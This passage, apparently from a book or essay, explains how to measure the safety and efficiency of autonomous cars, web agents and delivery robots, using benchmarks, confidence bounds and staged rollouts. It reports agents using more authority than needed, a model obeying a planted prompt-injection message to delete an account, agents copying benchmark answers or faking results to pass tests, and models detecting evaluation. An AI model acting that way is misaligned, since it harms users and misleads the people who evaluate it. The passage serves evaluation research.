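Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) fixed several of these gaps in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They added traffic lights and driving direction to the checks that multiply the score, and lane-keeping to the average. They also score each policy in two stages. The first stage scores the policy's initial plan. The second scores further plans made from artificial camera views of places near where the car could have ended up, giving more weight to views close to where the first plan led. They multiply the two stage scores because most of the checks are pass-or-fail and a crash in either stage should ruin the result. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with a full interactive simulation, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well the score predicts driving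 on real roads.

In tests of this kind, other cars now react to the policy but pedestrians still don't, so the tests can't show that people step out in front of cars that always yield.

The new version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. This avoids penalizing a car that briefly crosses into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, like the Waymo passing a delivery truck, but it would also excuse a car that ran a red light if the recorded driver did too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide real failures, since human driving is not always safe.

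A policy's total score can rise even when one of its component scores falls sharply. When Rao and colleagues trained a simpler version of their policy on more data, its total on this harder test rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for keeping successive plans consistent in the artificial scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A passenger would probably notice the car repeatedly changing its plan.

### Counting only tasks finished without a breach

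For agents that work in a web browser, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, propose a stricter combination. They attached 3,057 rules to 375 office tasks, such as asking before deleting a customer's record or staying out of financial reports. If C_t is 1 when the agent completes task *t* and 0 otherwise, and V_t is the number of rules it breaks on the way, completion under policy is

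CuP = (1/T) · Σ C_t · 1[V_t = 0],

where T is the number of tasks and the last factor is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 if it broke any.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without a breach | Share of completions without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

On average, 38% of completed tasks involved at least one breach, which a count of completions would have missed. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The differences between the columns are still informative. WebVoyager had the lowest rate of completion under policy, although its completions were the least likely to involve a breach. Levy and colleagues attribute the fewer breaches to the agent seldom getting far enough into a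 task for the rules to apply, not to better judgement.

A task also counts as a success in these rates if any of three attempts succeeded. When Levy and colleagues required the agent to finish without a breach on every attempt, the best agent succeeded on 5% of tasks. The 5% figure matters more to a firm that runs an agent on its customer records every day.

Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Some of that fall occurs simply because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. An agent that independently respects each rule 95% of the time will respect all of ten rules only 60% of the time. Scores from tasks with different numbers of rules are therefore hard to compare, and a company could improve its score just by writing fewer rules.

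The measure's worst defect is that it ignores what an agent does when it fails a task. Suppose one agent properly finishes 60 of 100 tasks and gives up harmlessly on the rest, while another properly finishes 61 and deletes the wrong records in the other 39. The second agent scores higher. Levy and colleagues therefore also report a risk ratio for each kind of rule, the number of breaches divided by the number of rules of that kind. This ratio includes the deletions, but it counts a missing confirmation the same as a leaked phone number if each breaks one rule.

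The benchmark also gives an agent credit for asking permission, and its simulated user approves every request. Real people approve most requests too, often without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did. An agent could therefore satisfy every consent rule and still depend on user approval that rarely blocks an action.

### Competence, restraint and resistance

The common test of agent safety combines even less information, since it scores only refusal and compliance. Li and Zhao want testers to report a separate score for each of their three questions about an action: whether it accomplishes what the user intended (competence), whether it stays within the authority she granted (restraint), and whether it is free of an attacker's control (resistance).

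The common test doesn't measure restraint, although Li and Zhao argue that using too much authority is the most frequent failure in ordinary use. In research they cite, models used no more authority than they needed throughout in under 15% of requests, with no attacker involved. One reason is that a narrow tool often requires more details, such as which folder to search, whereas a tool with access to the whole account may require none. The agent takes the easier tool, and nobody notices because the task succeeds.

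Training can also raise an agent's score on the common test while making the agent more dangerous. Li and Zhao describe a model trained to resist planted instructions that rejected over 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But when a planted message asked it to "demonstrate" an account-deletion feature on a real account, it obeyed in 78% of such attacks. The model without this training refused. The training had apparently taught the model to recognise the wording of attacks, and this message contained none of the usual words.

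An aligned action is defined as one that passes all three tests, but the share of such actions would be a poor substitute for the separate scores. An agent that leaves 30% of its tasks undone and one that finishes everything but oversteps its authority 30% of the time would both get 70%, even though the first wastes its user's time and the second may be reading her medical records without permission.

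Measuring restraint requires a record of what the user permitted, and most people never write one. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" may or may not have meant it to unsubscribe her from a charity's newsletter. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem. ST-WebAgentBench avoids it by writing out the rules for every task, which works for a company with written policies but not for an individual user. Li and Zhao also say that a method is not an improvement if it raises one score by lowering another. This standard is too strict to settle every choice, since under it nobody could justify moving from Obliging to Balanced.

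### Reporting cost beside accuracy

Agent leaderboards used to rank by accuracy alone, which favours whoever spends most on each attempt. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and plotted accuracy against cost. The most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a set of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

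*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) draws the frontier between cost and accuracy as a straight line between agents, because a user can mix two of them. If the user picks one agent with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, average cost and accuracy fall on the line between the two. Suppose one agent solves 20% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 60% at $5. An even mix solves 40% at $3, so a third agent that solves 35% at $3 isn't worth using, even though neither of the others dominates it. This reasoning is sound for money, which adds up across tasks. It is much less sound for harm, because choosing between a safe and a dangerous policy by coin toss each morning lowers the average harm without protecting the people who meet the dangerous one.

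The frontier also changes when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier once when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but three times when they counted the text the models processed. A buyer should recalculate the frontier with current prices and include the time spent supervising the agent, which neither measure covers.

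Scoring agents on both accuracy and cost still leaves out harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They used a language model to search the records of the runs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card. They also found tasks completed in ways that nobody would endorse on reflection. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online, and other agents had written plausible results into their code to pass the tests. Without the search, any of these runs that passed would have counted as successes on the leaderboard.

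### Guidelines for robots that move among people

A robot in a corridor affects people in ways that are harder to count than collisions. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, set out eight principles that came from a symposium. A robot should be safe, comfortable to be near, easy to understand, polite, aware of social norms and able to understand others, and it should take the initiative when everyone is stuck. The eighth is to behave appropriately for the context, which they treat as determining how much the other seven matter. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering lunch.

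They consider how best to combine these weights an open question, and they recommend no single score. Researchers should report a common set of measures, including whether the robot reached its goal, how often it hit walls, robots and people, how often it ran out of time, and how often it stopped making progress. Researchers should also state the settings behind each measure and show the spread of results as well as the average, because an average distance of two metres may include one person whom the robot brushed past at speed.

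Many participants argued that the best way to judge a robot is to ask the people who have met it questions such as how safe its movements were. Others pointed out that such surveys are expensive and hard to get right, and that the answers vary with culture and experience. Robot researchers and newcomers, for example, rated the same robots differently.

Familiarity with a robot can also distort collision counts. Several participants had seen robots with good records among their developers collide with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way, so their test measured their own skill at avoiding the robot as well as the robot's skill at avoiding them. No formula for combining the scores could have corrected this.

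### The rule each view would choose

Supporters of pricing would use a weighted sum of expected injuries, hours and rejected actions, with a published price for each, rather than a sum of scores between 0 and 1. A tenfold fall in crashes would then count as a tenfold fall. If they could measure crashes well enough, they would drop NAVSIM's time margin, because keeping a margin is a habit of careful drivers and not an outcome anyone wants for its own sake. They would consider multiplying scores together arbitrary, because the amount deducted for a given harm would depend on how productive the policy is.

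Those who see safety as a limit would set a threshold and rank only the policies that pass. They would want a separate threshold for each serious harm, so that a spotless record on privacy could not offset injuries. Completion under policy is more lenient because it only withholds credit for a breach, and an agent can earn that credit back on other tasks. Those who favor a threshold would also count breaches on failed tasks and reject any agent with too many. When a policy could harm people who never agreed to the risk, a threshold is the easiest rule to defend to them, provided the company fixes it before seeing the scores. Otherwise the company could choose 0.90 or 0.95 to suit the version it preferred.

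People who expect better models to remove most of the conflict among safety, alignment and efficiency claim that the Pareto frontier can move outward. A single score cannot show this, so they would ask for the whole frontier and its hypervolume. They would need to agree on the hypervolume's reference point in advance and test every method at several levels of caution. They would also want the simulated pedestrians to react to the policy, because predicting reactions gives a policy no advantage when pedestrians don't react.

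Those who think people's reactions determine how safe a policy is would score each policy separately with newcomers, with people used to it, and with people who try to exploit it, then compare the worst results. Suppose one taxi scores 0.99 for safety in a town where pedestrians wait and 0.88 in a town where they step out, while another scores 0.93 and 0.92. The first has the higher average, but supporters of this view would choose the second for a fleet that will operate in both towns, because its worst score is higher. They would still regard that choice as provisional, because a tester can only guess what habits people will form after a year of living with the taxis.

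## Measuring a live deployment

Once the taxis have been in a town for a year, anyone who has kept count can see what habits people have formed. Tests before release can't replace that count, because serious harms are too rare to appear in most tests, people change their behaviour as they get used to a policy, and developers keep updating it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, add that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, and that some models can detect when somebody is evaluating them. Participants in the agency's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, which have few established methods.

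### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a policy harms somebody with probability *p* on each trip, independently of every other trip. The chance of *n* trips without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. A tester who has seen *n* harmless trips can ask how large *p* could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a record. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

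This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

Waymo's first million driverless miles show that a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. Waymo reported no injuries over that distance, which put the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3 injury crashes per million miles. Its rate has since turned out to be 0.67, and at that rate a million miles would pass without an injury about half the time.

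For deaths, the distances are much longer. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated them from American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
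|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a record with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have grown since then. Going by Waymo's published totals, its cars drove about 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 18 months and 11 billion would take about 60 years. Large improvements need less driving to confirm, which is why Waymo's reduction in injuries is already far larger than chance would explain. The company does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too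 few miles for a meaningful comparison.

The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that nobody dies. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died when another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. One death raises the bound from 3/n to 4.74/n, and a second raises it to 6.30/n. Counting one death, regardless of who was to blame, therefore raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million.

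A tester can get answers sooner by counting milder events. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. But such counts predict deaths only if the ratio of minor collisions to deaths stays the same, and a fleet that moves from city streets to freeways may have fewer minor collisions and more deaths.

Trips are not independent either. The San Francisco power cut stalled dozens of cars at once because they ran the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how such correlation affects reliability claims. A common rough correction divides the number of trips by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of trips in a group, such as all of one robot's trips in a day, and *r* is the correlation between trips in the same group. If each robot makes 30 trips a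 day and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so 1,000 trips are equivalent to about 256 independent ones.

### What an update does to old evidence

The rule of three applies to one policy in one setting. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Strigini (2025) points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do.

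The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, dates the broad rollout to mid-September and the first known case to 22 September. Engineers noticed cases rising in October and traced the cause. The company received 12 citations before the November fix reached every car. The millions of miles driven before August could not have revealed the fault, because the earlier software did not have it.

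One cautious approach is to restart the count after each major change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes roughly this position. It argues that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that carrying evidence over is probably infeasible with machine learning because nobody can explain exactly what changed. Restarting leaves very little evidence for each version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three main versions of Waymo's software in 11 months and about 116 million miles. If each version drove a third of those miles without a death, that record would show only that its death rate was below 7.8 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human rate. Waymo therefore pools its versions and relies on separate checks before release to establish that a new one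 is safe.

Evidence from before a change in conditions can also count in part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely all winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor states how confident she is that summer is no more dangerous, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with her beliefs and the driving record. In their example, she is 90% confident, and 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios reduce the number of summer scenarios she needs by about 120. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove her doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They have not yet extended the method to software updates, where such doubt is usually greater because a new release may drive better in general but worse beside school buses.

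### Which driver to compare with

Waymo compares its cars' crash record with that of everyone who drives in the same areas to learn how replacing those drivers changes the number of crashes. That is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to admit the cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may mainly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

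Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars partly tests this objection. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Limiting the comparison to newer cars therefore hardly changed the result.

A learned driving policy might be safer than the average human driver but more dangerous than a sober one. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If those crashes disappeared and the distance people drove hardly changed, the human rate would fall from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to about 0.64. A policy with a rate of 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles would then be 27% below the average driver's rate but about 24% above the sober driver's. This estimate is crude, since some of those crashes would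 have happened anyway. A better one would need the number of miles that drunk people drive in each city, which nobody records.

Modelling the driver avoids the need for that number. Waymo's older model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either Waymo's software or the NIEON model. In 16 simulated conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. All 16 conflicts came from fatal crashes, so preventing 12 is a large improvement on the drivers who were really there. But the software prevented only two more collisions than the modelled attentive driver, a difference that could easily be due to chance.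 The simulations also start once the conflict exists, so they don't measure the ability to avoid conflicts in the first place.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. The new model also predicts what she would do. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, base it on a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep their surprise low. It repeats these steps many times a second:

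1. The modelled driver sees another car only as an angle in her field of view, and notices that it is closing in when the angle grows fast enough.
2. She imagines many ways the other car could move. At first she favours those that obey the rules of the road, but she stops doing so if the car breaks them.
3. Surprise builds up as events depart from what she expected and wanted. When the total passes a threshold, she abandons her current plan.
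4. She compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the best expected outcome, counting collisions, harsh braking and leaving the lane against it. Moving her foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it matched how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car swerves across. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on Canadian driving-simulator data in which a car fails to yield at a junction. The model reproduced many details of how people had responded.

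That is good evidence that the model behaves like a person. It doesn't show that the model is the "careful and competent" driver of Waymo's announcement, because people may not drive as they should. The verdict on a policy also depends heavily on the model's settings. At 15 metres per second, a reference driver who reacts half a second later travels 7.5 metres further before braking, so a policy that would have done worse than the quicker-reacting driver may do better than the slower one. Four of the model's seven authors work for Waymo, which uses it to assess its own cars. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how much a verdict depends on the settings. I want a regulator to fix the settings before anyone sees the results.

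### Recording alignment and efficiency in use

Crash reports don't record whether passengers got what they wanted or how long other people on the street had to wait. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams. An operator who wants a fuller picture can record several other measures, but each can mislead.

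| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Somebody saw the policy about to do the wrong thing | Overrides also fall when people stop watching |
| Complaints | Harm or annoyance missing from the logs | Bystanders often don't know whom to complain to |
| Reversed actions | A user rejected the result once she saw it | Nobody can reverse a sent message or a missed flight |
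| Abandoned tasks | The policy got stuck, or the user gave up on it | Stopping is sometimes right, for instance when an agent lacks permission |
| Delays to others | Costs that the operator doesn't bear | The policy's own log rarely contains them |
| Supervision and repair time | How much human work remains | Staff forget the half-minutes |

Planting a few harmless errors makes the override count more useful because it helps estimate what share of errors supervisors catch. Anthropic similarly planted dangerous commands to see whether testers would stop them. Suppose supervisors override 8 tasks in every 1,000 and catch 40% of the planted errors. The policy is then making about 20 errors per 1,000 tasks. If overrides fall to 5 the next quarter and the catch rate falls to 20%, errors have risen to about 25 per 1,000 tasks, even though the override count alone makes the policy look better. These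 estimates assume that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones.

The most direct measure of alignment is an audit, in which the operator picks tasks at random and measures the share that people reject once they know the outcome. The operator can also track how people are adapting by repeating the audit every few months and separating the results for newcomers and experienced users.

### Expanding in stages

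After *n* harmless trips, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the operator must be prepared for up to 3*m*/*n* harms in the next *m* trips. That is about 3 harms if *m* equals *n*, and about 30 if *m* is ten times *n*. Each stage should therefore be small enough that the operator could defend the worst plausible result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each expansion to the statistical confidence gained so far.

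A stage can reveal only the faults that its setting brings out, so a trial during the school holidays would have missed the trouble with buses. Stages need varied conditions as well as a lot of driving, and the operator must be able to return to an earlier stage. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could drive into a construction zone at speed because they failed to recognise it or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A staged release is meant to let the operator narrow the service in this way when warning signs appear, before a serious crash.

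Before-and-after comparisons mix the effect of a new version with the effects of the season, the roads and people's growing familiarity. An operator can avoid this by randomly assigning the old version to some vehicles and the new version to others in the same places and weeks. If people can't tell the versions apart, they may react to both in the same way, so an operator who wants to measure reactions should randomly assign a version to each district or ward instead.

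The sample size for each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Detecting a fall in rejected actions from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 tasks per group, which a busy service completes in a day. Detecting a fall in injuries from 1 in 100,000 trips to 1 in 200,000 takes about 4.7 million trips per group. Randomised comparison can therefore answer most questions about alignment and efficiency quickly, but rarely the ones about serious harm.

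### Making the case for safety

When a developer can't establish that a system is safe from crash counts alone, it has to use other evidence too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk on certain streets, and divides it into claims about particular hazards until each is narrow enough to test. Waymo says it evaluates every new version this way against set criteria before release, then uses its crash statistics to check that the process works.

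For the school bus, one branch of the safety case might claim that the car never passes an extended stop arm, because it detects the arm and no other goal can override the decision to wait. The car would have passed tests of the first part of that argument in August 2025, but the second part had become false, because avoiding an obstruction could override waiting. If engineers had written the second part down and linked it to the prediction software, the update would have triggered a new test. But a safety case covers only hazards that somebody thought of, and its author usually wants to release the product. It is more useful if an outsider can reject it and it lists in advance the observations that would make its author withdraw it.

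### A hospital delivery robot, worked from start to finish

The hospital in this example and its figures are invented. The hospital wants robots to carry medicines and samples to its wards, which porters now do with trolleys. Four weeks of observation show that a trolley bumps into someone on about 1 trip in 1,000. Old incident records suggest that 1 trip in 100,000 injures someone badly enough to need treatment.

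The hospital starts with four robots on eight wards, each making 30 trips a day. Every week, staff draw lots to decide which four wards get robots and which keep porters. The hospital wants to be 95% confident that robots bump into people less often than trolleys do. By the rule of three, 3,000 trips without a contact would be enough, and so would 6,300 trips with no more than two. The two trials are equally likely to pass a robot that bumps into people as often as a trolley does, but the longer trial is much less likely to fail a robot that rarely bumps into anyone.

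| True rate of contacts | Chance of passing with 0 in 3,000 trips | Chance of passing with 2 or fewer in 6,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 87% |

The hospital chooses 6,300 trips, which take nearly eight weeks, and publishes its rules before the first one:

- *Stop at once*: a robot injures someone who then needs treatment, or holds up a resuscitation team.
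- *End the trial*: a third contact occurs, since the robots can no longer pass.
- *Expand*: the robots finish with no more than two contacts, nurses reject no more than 20 of 600 deliveries, and the saving in staff time is at least 3 minutes per delivery at the bottom of its confidence range.

Nurses judge the 600 randomly chosen deliveries at the end of the shift, when they know what arrived, how promptly it came and whether it was useful. The limit is 20 rejections because a count that low puts the true rejection rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Staff time includes loading, unloading, rescuing stuck robots, correcting mistakes and waiting for a robot to clear a doorway.

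On trip 5,100, a robot waiting for a lift delays a resuscitation team by nine seconds. The hospital stops all four robots, although a composite score would have been high because the patient is unharmed, there has been one contact, and the nurses are pleased. The supplier changes the software so that an emergency call sends every robot to the nearest wall, away from lifts. This changes how the robots move, so the hospital discards the data from the 5,100 trips and starts measuring again.

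| Measure | Limit | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries needing treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Resuscitation teams held up | 0 | 0 |
| Contacts in 6,300 trips | 2 | 1 |
| Deliveries rejected, of 600 | 20 | 14 |
| Staff minutes per delivery, porters | none | 9.0 |
| Staff minutes per delivery, robots | none | 4.3 |
| Minutes saved, with lower 95% bound | bound of at least 3 | 4.7 (bound 3.7) |

The robots pass, and the hospital expands to 12 robots on 12 wards, which make about 10,800 trips a month. It will go back to four robots if any month has seven or more contacts. That will happen by chance in about 2% of months if the true rate is 1 contact in 4,000 trips, and in about 91% of months if the rate has risen to the limit of 1 in 1,000. Staff also record whether each contact involved a visitor or a colleague. A rise among colleagues would suggest that staff have learned to step in front of the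 robots because the robots always stop.

Any later change to the navigation software goes first to four randomly chosen robots, while the other eight keep the old version. Each trial takes nearly eight weeks, which is too long to test monthly releases, so the hospital accepts no more than two changes a year, apart from urgent fixes.

None of this shows that the robots injure fewer people than porters do. The second trial shows only that their injury rate is below 1 in 2,100 trips. Showing that they match the porters' rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trips without an injury, or about 2.3 years with all 12 robots, and the software will have changed several times by then. For serious injury, the safety case has to rely mainly on the design. A loaded robot weighs 40 kilograms and its motor cannot drive it faster than 0.8 metres per second, so it hits with about a fifth of the energy of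 a 60-kilogram trolley at walking pace. A frail patient can still break a hip after a gentle bump, so the hospital keeps the robots off the ward where patients are relearning to walk.
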